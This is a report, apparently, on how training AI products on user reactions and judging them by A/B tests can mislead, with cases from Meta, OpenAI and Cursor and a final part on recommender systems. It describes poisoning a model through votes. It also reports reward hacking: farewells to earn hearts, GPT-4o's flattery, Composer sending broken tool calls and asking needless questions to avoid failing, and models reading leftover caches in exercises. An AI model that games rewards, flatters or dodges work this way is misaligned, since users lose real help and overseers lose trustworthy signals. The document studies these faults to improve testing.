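If only the number of poisoned votes matters, the results will be the same across each row. If only their share matters, 100 poisoned votes out of 10,000 will have the same effect as 1,000 out of 100,000. The larger dataset also means more training steps, so, as in Kojima's experiment, the developer needs to train an extra copy on the smaller dataset for the same number of steps.

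The clean comparison model should train on the same ordinary votes, with other ordinary votes in place of the poisoned ones. The original model isn't a good substitute, because training on ordinary votes can change the answers too. Another copy could train on the attacker's prompts and the model's replies, with thumbs up and down assigned at random. If this copy also comes to prefer the falsehood, the attacker's choice of votes isn't the whole cause.

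The developer should write the test questions before training and keep them, along with the exact sentences in their answers, out of the training data. Some questions should ask about the falsehood directly. Others should ask about related subjects or invite open-ended answers in which the falsehood might come up, to find out how far it spreads. Whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which copy of the model produced them. The developer also needs a general test that includes normal writing, because results from a model that has stopped working properly would be a poor indication of what users would see.

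Each dose needs several training runs, because chance affects how a model turns out. Even if an attack fails in all 60 runs at some dose, its true success rate could be as high as about 5%. The developer should also count how many poisoned votes get through each filter. Otherwise, when an attack fails, the developer won't know whether the filters worked or the votes that got through had too little effect, and so which defence to rely on.

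Staff could test the filters under realistic conditions by casting marked votes through the product's normal interface. Software would send these votes to the isolated copies and block them from the real training data. The marks could fail and let votes into the real training data, which is another reason to use a harmless falsehood. The developer should release none of the copies, even those that seem unaffected, because a backdoor can stay hidden until somebody uses its trigger.

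## Meta, OpenAI and Cursor: live tests on customers

Feedback can train a model to behave badly even when nobody intends harm. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each trained a commercial product on customers' reactions and run A/B tests on customers to see whether the product improved. Meta's chatbot started saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, ChatGPT flattered people, and Cursor's coding model learned to avoid tasks it might get wrong. The A/B tests did little to reveal these problems because they mostly counted the same kinds of reaction the companies had trained on.

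### How Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts

People using the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, by holding a finger on it. They do this for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to get more hearts.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The comparison accounted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it shows only a correlation. Someone who already likes chatting with an AI will probably give more hearts and return more often, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more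 people.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. It learned from a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the examples. About 85% of the time, the model scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because people seldom give refusals a heart.

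P[Love] scores could be used to forecast the results of live tests. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, and calculated each one's average P[Love] score on the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these scores and the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The last step was to train the chatbot itself, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four replies to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made that reply more likely. In outline, training tried to raise

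0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × P[Love]

while a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The helpfulness and safety scores came from two other reward models, which had learned from paid annotators. Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, with *w* set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

The version with a weight of 0 went through the same training without the hearts, so the hearts are the only planned difference between the versions. This makes the experiment better than a comparison with last month's release.

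### Meta's three-way test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million replies | Change in hearts (95% interval) | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
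| 0.3 | about 1,280 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned versions by person, and one enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts. If the true margin of error is 10% wider, the smaller gain is no longer statistically significant by the usual test. The larger gain would remain significant with a margin almost three times as wide. The paper gives the number of prompts but not the number of people, so readers can't correct the intervals.

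With more weight on hearts, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye too often. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. When somebody typed gibberish, this version wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and it did the same on the next two turns.

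Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, but signs of it had already appeared. "Bye" had become nearly three times as common, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In one example from the lower weight, the chatbot answers a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

The farewells explain little of the gain. At the highest weight, about 2% more replies contained "bye" than before. If each of these became twice as likely to get a heart, hearts would rise by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. It's harder to say whether that counts as reward hacking, since a lonely person may want a warmer reply. But the helpfulness score also fell as the weight rose, and fewer follow-up questions could mean that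 the chatbot was finding out less about what people needed.

The researchers controlled the problem by trying several weights and preferring a lower one. They also suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

Another team avoided this kind of training. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications to get people to watch videos. People are much more likely to click when a notification names a pop idol or gives a specific number. The team found that training directly on clicks could amplify this preference until the model invented details that weren't in the video. So it used click predictions only to choose between finished drafts and left reinforcement learning for later.

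### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its faulty update to everyone. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI usually tests many such adjustments separately before combining them.

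Much of what is known about the decision to release it comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on a small number of users, who preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

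The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off and that its hands-on testing didn't specifically cover sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

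OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than its testers' impressions and began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. It reached everyone on Friday, and users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

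Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman's admission covered "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI kept it anyway to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, as the current version usually is, even a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic the new version was than GG.

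Nobody has published a measurement of how much harm HH did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to measure harm directly, but they don't show the effect of HH, because it was the default for only a few days, some of the conversations began before it, and there is no comparison group.

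### Which change caused the flattery?

OpenAI's first explanation, in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May was more cautious. It called its findings an "early assessment" and wrote that each change may have contributed:

- The changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
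- Feedback from users sometimes favours agreeable replies, so the new reward had probably amplified the problem.
- In some cases memory made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported the firmer conclusion that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment to support it.

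Changes that are harmless on their own can easily cause harm when combined. Suppose the main reward prefers a candid reply to a flattering one by 1 point, and two new signals each prefer the flattering reply by 2 points. If a company adds one new signal with a weight of 0.2, the main reward keeps a weight of 0.8, and the candid reply wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If it adds both at that weight, the main reward's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6, which testing each signal separately would not have shown.

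OpenAI could find out what happened by retraining the model with every on/off combination of the three changes, which gives eight versions. Staff could test all eight for sycophancy without showing any to customers. For example, they could ask each version the same questions twice, as a user who holds one opinion and as a user who holds the opposite, and count how often the answer changes to suit the user.

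In 2026, OpenAI published a clearer diagnosis of a stranger fault. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The cause was that the reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That reward wasn't based on customers' reactions, but OpenAI's way of tracing the fault would also work for rewards that are. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was roughly 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others, which points strongly to the personality.

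Removing the reward didn't end the problem. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again. Restoring an old checkpoint also doesn't end a problem if conversations with the faulty version are already in the training data for the next checkpoint. A company therefore needs to record which checkpoint produced each conversation.

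### What OpenAI changed in its testing

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. Staff can now block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is their own impressions. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI had published little about the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even updates it expects to be subtle, and to list their known faults.

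Letting testers overrule the metrics would have dealt with HH, since the testers were right. OpenAI's other plan, to give "long-term user satisfaction" much more weight in training, is less reassuring. In the A/B test, people were already more likely to return to HH each day. A longer test of the same kind might have favoured HH by even more, because people who depend on a flattering chatbot keep using it. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to keep users coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

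### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

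0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real formula also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. That is probably a real benefit, unless the accepted suggestions also became shorter or more obvious. Cursor doesn't report whether they did.

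Composer handles larger jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. In March 2026, Cursor said it was retraining Composer on customers' live reactions as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the current checkpoint, so Cursor has little need for the correction Cornell's researchers applied to old data. Customers usually react within an hour of an edit. A single reaction provides little information, but Cursor can average over a very large number of them before each update.

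Composer still gets most of its training from sources other than customers' reactions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. The gains from one major version to the next therefore can't be credited to customers' reactions.

For the live training itself, Jackson and colleagues published these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

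| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit stays in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| Customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the number of customers, the length of the test, the starting rates or any margin of error. Chance is probably the smallest concern. If customers originally kept 70% of edits, a test with about 13,000 independent edits in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a relative rise of 2.28%, and Cursor presumably had far more edits than that. It's harder to know what caused the change, because the new version was also faster, and people may complain less about the same answer when they get it sooner. There is also no long-term comparison with an unchanged checkpoint, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the gains lasted or how much of them came from customers getting used to Composer.

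### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which live training taught Composer to avoid failure by not doing the work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

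If success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0, which is better. Training made real attempts less likely because most of them failed, and some of the probability they lost went to broken calls, so broken calls became more likely without being rewarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

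In the second case, Composer asked too many questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer to clarify. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but because of a flaw in the reward, asking never scored worse than editing, however many questions Composer asked. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

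Tab has a similar option, since it earns 0 for showing nothing. Its designers wanted it to show nothing when it was unsure. A customer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, whereas one who asks Composer to fix a bug needs an answer.

The needless questions could also have improved Cursor's A/B results. For example, 60 of 100 requests might be simple and 40 risky, with customers keeping 90% of the simple edits and 50% of the risky ones.

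| | Edits every time | Asks a question on half the risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 80 |
| Edits kept | 74 | 64 |
| Share of edits kept | 74% | 80% |

If customers respond to the questions by doing those jobs themselves, the second model does less work, but the share of its edits that customers keep rises by six points. Cursor's published figures don't include the number of edits, so they don't rule out some of this effect.

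### How a sound A/B test can approve a worse model

The same thing can happen with any outcome that a company trains a model to raise. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for advice, and 200 of them have a bad plan. Those 200 give a thumbs-up to 20% of replies that object to their plan and 60% of replies that endorse it. The other 800 give a thumbs-up to 50% of the replies they get. The company trains on thumbs-up, and the new model learns to object less.

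| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans it objects to | 180 | 60 |
| Bad plans it endorses | 20 | 140 |
| Thumbs-up from people with a bad plan | 48 | 96 |
| Thumbs-up from everyone else | 400 | 400 |
| Overall approval | 44.8% | 49.6% |

A randomised test will correctly show that the new model raises approval by 4.8 percentage points. That doesn't prove people got better advice, because the new model encouraged 120 more of them to pursue a bad plan. A larger test would measure the rise in approval more precisely but still wouldn't count the bad plans.

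User approval may have been a reasonable guide to quality before OpenAI trained on it, if good replies usually earned more thumbs-up than bad ones. But training on approval favours anything that raises it, whether or not the replies get better. Choosing between finished models by approval can have the same effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI selected for approval twice, first in training and then when it tested several candidates and released the one users liked best.

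All three companies tested something close to what they had trained on:

| | Meta | OpenAI | Cursor (Composer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions used in training | Hearts | Thumbs up and down, with other rewards | Responses to edits and replies |
| What the A/B test measured | Hearts | Thumbs, preferences between replies, usage | Edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups, waiting time |
| What exposed the fault | Reading replies and counting words | Testers' impressions, then public complaints | Monitoring, at least for the needless questions |

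Cursor Router, a newer product launched in July 2026, has a similar weakness. It decides which company's model should handle each request and, according to O'Keefe and Volkov's *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, learns from what customers do next. A reply counts as a success if they move on to another task and as a failure if they correct the model. The team then tested the router on live traffic and reported higher user satisfaction than with Fable, an Anthropic model, at 68% lower cost.

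The post doesn't describe a separate measure of satisfaction, so the live test probably used the same signal. Customers move on when they're satisfied, but also when they miss a mistake or fix it themselves. If a cheap model makes more of the mistakes people overlook, the router will learn to use it more, and the test will show high satisfaction. Someone would have to inspect the finished code to find those mistakes.

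xAI published two separate measures for its Grok 4.1 model. During a rollout in November 2025, xAI showed users replies from the old and new models without saying which was which, and they preferred the new one 64.78% of the time. The company also measured sycophancy directly, as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* gives the scores as 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the one that doesn't, on a scale where lower is better. The preference figure alone would have said nothing about sycophancy.

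### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas customers have work to do and will object if the model doesn't do it. If the reward truly captures what customers want, raising it must make the model better, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

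Models in training can cheat on simulated exercises by finding a hidden answer, which real work usually doesn't contain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which an AI agent removes a feature from a program and the model has to write it again. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out how to read part of the deleted function from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) adds that models looked for solutions in a project's saved history. These tricks defeat the purpose of an exercise, but in real work a programmer might be grateful to a model that recovered a lost function from a cache.

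But the rest of the argument depends on the reward capturing what customers want, and that is in doubt. For a fault to lower the reward, a customer has to notice it, notice it soon enough for the training data, and react in a way that the reward counts against the model. Code that doesn't run usually meets all three conditions. A security hole that nobody finds for six months is noticed too late, because Composer's feedback normally arrives within an hour. Flattery doesn't prompt the right reaction, because people may like it. Customers could see the needless questions, but the questions didn't lower the reward.

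The GPT-4o update partly supports Cursor's view. Real users exposed the sycophancy within days, but they did so by complaining in public. The thumbs ratings and return visits in the A/B test had favoured the model. Customers can be good at finding faults if a company pays attention to more than the reactions it trains on.

Cursor has other checks. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes CursorBench, a set of test tasks built from the company's own engineering work. A model that avoided edits by asking questions would do badly on CursorBench because it has to finish the task. In live experiments, the company tracks several signals and looks for consistent movement across them instead of maximising one. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes separate tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that don't call for an edit.

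These checks remain useful only as long as Cursor keeps them separate from training. Robinson explains that Cursor uses customers' ratings and A/B tests between checkpoints to help decide which weaknesses to work on next, and that its developers then create new tests and training tasks for those weaknesses. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but after several rounds, a good score on those measures may show only that Cursor trained for them.

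### What a better live test would measure

Suhr and Artzi avoided much of this problem by paying people to judge whether the agent had followed each instruction, and by keeping those judgements out of training. A company can do the same with a random sample of real conversations. For a chatbot, graders could check facts and decide whether the advice was sound, without knowing which version gave it or whether the user liked it. For a coding model, experienced programmers could review the edits, and automated tools could check for security flaws. Companies should measure how much work is completed as well as the success rate, because a model can raise its success rate by avoiding difficult jobs.

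The graders should see conversations both with and without feedback, since people who give feedback may differ from those who don't. They should also see extra conversations from the areas where the reward changed most, which at Meta would be role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Some effects take longer to appear. Cursor could check whether an edit was still there after 30 and 90 days, and whether somebody had to repair it. OpenAI could ask people a month later whether they had acted on ChatGPT's advice and how it had turned out. Either company would have to keep each user on the same version until then. It would also have to follow up with people who had stopped using the product, because the most dissatisfied may be the first to leave.

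Detecting rare harms also requires large test groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but the test would expose many of them to a model that might be harmful. A company should therefore start with tests that don't involve customers, then expand the live test in stages and stop if the early results are bad.

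A product that keeps learning needs more than two groups:

| Group | Model it receives | What a comparison with the first group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Retrained regularly on customers' reactions | |
| No reactions | Retrained as often, on everything except the reactions | The effect of learning from reactions |
| Frozen | The checkpoint from the first day | The effect of all the retraining |

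Meta's version with a weight of 0 served as the second group for one round. OpenAI would have benefited from such a group because it changed memory, data and rewards in the same update. Reactions from the second and third groups would have to stay out of the training data to avoid interference. Customers in the third group would also need to know that they might be using an older product for months.

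The frozen checkpoint has to come from before the problem started. GG would have been a poor choice for OpenAI because it was already sycophantic. A company that keeps checkpoints from several dates can run the same sycophancy test on each new model and all the old ones, and so detect a change too gradual to show up in a comparison with last month's version. Customers need to try only one or two of the old checkpoints.

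## Recommendation systems: when test groups share training data

A recommendation system chooses videos, posts, products or adverts for each person, usually by predicting how that person will react. The model that makes these predictions trains on a log of earlier reactions. In an A/B test of two recommendation algorithms, both commonly train on the same log of all users' reactions, so each learns partly from reactions to the other's recommendations.

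Random assignment doesn't prevent interference between test groups that share training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) named this interference "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. It could also affect tests of chat assistants if customers' reactions to each version are used to train both.

### The effect of full deployment

A company that tests a new algorithm wants to know what would happen if everyone had it. Let *Y*(*a*, *D*) be the average satisfaction of people who use algorithm *a* when it has trained on data *D*. In a simplified form of the definitions that Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, sets out, the company wants

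wanted = *Y*(new, *D*ₙₑw) − *Y*(old, *D*ₒₗd)

where *D*ₙₑw is the data the company would collect if everyone used the new algorithm, and *D*ₒₗd is the data it would collect if everyone used the old one. This is the effect of full deployment. The test instead gives

measured = *Y*(new, *D*ₘᵢₓ) − *Y*(old, *D*ₘᵢₓ)

where *D*ₘᵢₓ is the pooled log. Subtracting one line from the other gives the error:

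measured − wanted = [*Y*(new, *D*ₘᵢₓ) − *Y*(new, *D*ₙₑw)] − [*Y*(old, *D*ₘᵢₓ) − *Y*(old, *D*ₒₗd)]

The error is what the new algorithm gains from pooling training data minus what the old one gains. The test is still right if pooling helps both equally, but it underestimates the new algorithm if pooling helps the old one more. Adding users makes the company more confident in the result without removing the error.

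### How the wrong algorithm can win

Suppose a platform has equal numbers of old and new videos. Old videos satisfy 50% of viewers and new ones satisfy 60%, but the platform doesn't know this. The old algorithm never tries new videos, so it scores 50%. The new algorithm picks a video at random a fifth of the time, which satisfies 55% of viewers on average. This exploration teaches it that new videos are better, and it shows them the rest of the time. Its score is

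0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 55% = 59%

In a test with pooled logs, the old algorithm learns from data on how well new videos did with the other group. It starts to show those videos all the time and scores 60%, because it benefits from the other group's exploration without showing anyone a random video.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same algorithm | 50% | 59% | +9 points |
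| Test with pooled logs | 60% | 59% | −1 point |
| Test with separate logs | 50% | 59% | +9 points |

The company would keep the old algorithm and switch off the new one. Satisfaction might stay at 60% for a while, since the log still contains the other group's reactions. But nobody tries the new videos that people upload, so the score drifts back towards 50% after the test has ended.

The 60% is accurate for the old algorithm running alongside the exploring one, but not for the old algorithm running alone. The company could keep 1% of viewers on the exploring algorithm, give everyone else the old one, and score 59.99% overall, provided that the 1% supplied enough data.

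Pooling training data can also make an algorithm worse. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* simulates a 2025 example in which the new algorithm uses a fact about each user that the old one doesn't have. For example, the new algorithm might have data on who likes horror films and show horror only to them. The old algorithm, trained on the log without that data, would learn that horror gets excellent reactions and recommend it to people who hate it. In the simulation, this kind of harm to the old algorithm lasted for the whole test, which would lead a company to overrate the new algorithm.

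Brennan and colleagues looked for interference in a test on a large commercial recommender. The test assigned whole countries to the existing algorithm or to one that promoted recently published content. Countries on the existing algorithm also started to see more recent content, especially if their tastes overlapped with those of countries on the new one, as would be expected if the two algorithms learned from each other. In countries on the new algorithm, overlap made almost no difference, so the influence went mostly from the new algorithm to the existing one.

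They point out that this evidence isn't fully rigorous, because it compares each country's behaviour before and during the test. People might also have shared recent videos with friends abroad, which would produce a similar pattern without any shared training data.

### Separate data for each group

The most obvious remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own users' reactions. This works in the video example because half the log is enough to learn which of two kinds of video people prefer. A real system must predict reactions to a huge number of items, and its predictions get worse with less data.

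This loss can bias the comparison too. Suppose a full log would add 8 points to satisfaction if it all came from the new algorithm's users and 2 points if it all came from the old algorithm's users. Suppose also that half as much data adds half as much, and that the algorithms are otherwise equally good. Under full deployment, the new algorithm would lead by 6 points. In a test with a pooled log, each group gains 5 points and the lead disappears. With separate logs, the groups gain 4 points and 1 point, so the measured lead is 3. In Brennan and colleagues' model, which makes these assumptions, separate data removes only half of the error. Real models usually gain less from each extra example, so separate data would probably remove more than half of the error in practice.

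Si's simulation exposed a further problem. It represents a video platform that ranks each video by

*α* × (predicted chance that the viewer finishes it) + (predicted viewing time)

The old algorithm has an *α* of 10 and the new one an *α* of 9, so the new one shows more long videos. Si ran each test 100 times with 1.28 million simulated users and compared the measured effect on the share of short videos with the true effect of full deployment. He also ran A/A tests, in which both groups get the same algorithm. Any difference detected in an A/A test is a false alarm, and the usual statistical test should produce one about 5% of the time.

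| How the models train | Average error, half of users on new | Average error, a fifth on new | Spread between repeated tests, half on new | False alarms in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pooled data | +1.8 points | +1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Not at all during the test | +1.1 | +1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| On separate data | −0.3 | −1.9 | 1.5 | 94% |
| On weighted data | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Training each group's model only on that group's data nearly removed the average error when the groups were equal, but it gave a false alarm in 94% of A/A tests, where both groups run the same algorithm. Even then, two models trained on different people's reactions drift apart by chance. The usual margin of error covers only chance differences between users, and leaves out this drift because everyone in a group shares one model. In the simulation, the margin was about a fifteenth of the correct size. A company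 could measure the drift by training several models for each group, but each model would have even less data.

When only a fifth of users had the new algorithm, training each model on its own group's data did no better than training both on pooled data, because the two groups supplied very different amounts of training data. A company can avoid this imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the test.

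Freezing both models for the length of the test didn't work well either. Neither model can learn from the other group's users, but the new algorithm also can't learn from its own choices, as it would after a full launch.

Keeping each test group's data separate is also expensive. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, note that a company would have to keep two sets of records and train two sets of neural networks for each test. Large platforms run many tests at once, and if ten tests each needed two equal groups of their own, each model would get 5% of the data.

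### Separating the videos as well

Some platforms divide the videos as well as the viewers, so that each group sees only its own share. This stops the two algorithms from learning about the same videos. Brennan and colleagues compared designs in a small simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. Dividing both users and items reduced the error most in their main comparison.

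But viewers then have fewer videos to choose from. *The Price of Isolation*, by Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap (2026), measured the effect of this on a live short-video platform by giving every group the same algorithm. The researchers kept 10% of viewers in a group and cut the share of creators whose videos those viewers could see from 70% to 10%. Time spent on new content from unfamiliar creators fell by 12.3%. In a group with 2% of viewers and creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of how to promote new creators are about new content from unfamiliar creators.

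One might expect a big platform to escape the problem, because 10% of a huge catalogue is still huge. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how rare outstanding matches are. If a viewer's best match among *n* videos determines their enjoyment, and the viewer can see only a share *p* of them, the loss is approximately

- ln(1/*p*) / (ln *n* + 0.577) if the chance of a better match falls off exponentially
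- 1 − *p*^(1/*α*) if it falls off more slowly, as a power law with exponent *α* (a different *α* from Si's).

With a tenth of the catalogue, the first formula gives a loss of 31% for a thousand videos and 11% for a billion. The second gives 21% for both if *α* is 10, because it doesn't depend on *n*. A viewer's one perfect video is probably in the other nine-tenths, however large the platform is. Two groups of the same size should lose about the same amount, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but it applies to a platform with a tenth of the videos.

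### Weighted training

Si's own remedy lets each model use the whole log but gives more weight to examples that its own algorithm would have produced. A separate model looks at each example and estimates the probability *g* that it came from the new algorithm's group. If a share *p* of users have the new algorithm, the weights are

- *g* / *p* when training the new algorithm's model
- (1 − *g*) / (1 − *p*) when training the old algorithm's model.

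Suppose the two groups are the same size and the new algorithm produced 80% of the views of one kind of long video. Each of those views gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 in the new model and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 in the old one. If both algorithms show a kind of video equally often, its weight is 1 in both models, and neither loses any data. In the example with the wrong winner, only the new algorithm finds new videos for itself, so their weight in the old algorithm's model is 0, and the old algorithm's score stays at 50%.

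Si proves that, if the estimates of *g* are accurate, each model trains on the mix of examples its own algorithm produces. No other weights that achieve this have a smaller average square, which he uses to measure how much chance affects the result. The estimates don't seem to need much precision. In the simulation, the two algorithms made similar choices, so the model that estimated *g* was only slightly better than guessing, but weighting still gave the smallest average error of the four methods.

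It still gave false alarms in 45% of A/A tests for the share of short videos, 9% for viewing time and 11% for finishing rate. A company that used the standard margin of error with this method would often see effects that weren't there. Brennan and colleagues say it may also be hard to estimate how likely each algorithm is to recommend each item. The results come from a simulation with simple models.

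A cruder method is to either keep or discard each example. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Dable, a Korean advertising company whose models choose an advert and bid for the space to show it. A losing bid leaves no reaction in the log, so the two models can differ in which adverts they learn about and which auctions they win. The researchers filtered out examples from the old model if the new one would have chosen a very different advert or bid much less.

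They also built a reference to check the result against, which few companies do:

1. For two days, the new model served all the traffic in the experiment and trained only on its own data. The researchers then froze a copy as the reference.
2. For the next two days, the old and new models each served half the traffic, which produced a mixed log.
3. For three more days, the reference ran beside four models that used the mixed log in different ways, each with a fifth of the traffic.

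A good method should produce a model that behaves like the reference, because the aim is to predict what the new model would do by itself. A cost per click close to the reference's is therefore better than a lower one. The reference's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency. The cost was 9.73 for the model trained on pooled data, 10.74 for the one trained only on its own group's data, and 20.02 and 24.94 for the two filtered models.

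The apparent advantage of filtering is uncertain because the experiment covered one advertiser for three days, and the reference's 95% interval, 13.33 to 32.16, overlaps with all the others. The reference had also learned from earlier days than the other models, so a change in the market could explain some of the gap. The procedure is more valuable than the result, because a company that ran it for longer could find out how inaccurate its ordinary tests are.

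### Assigning whole countries or whole weeks

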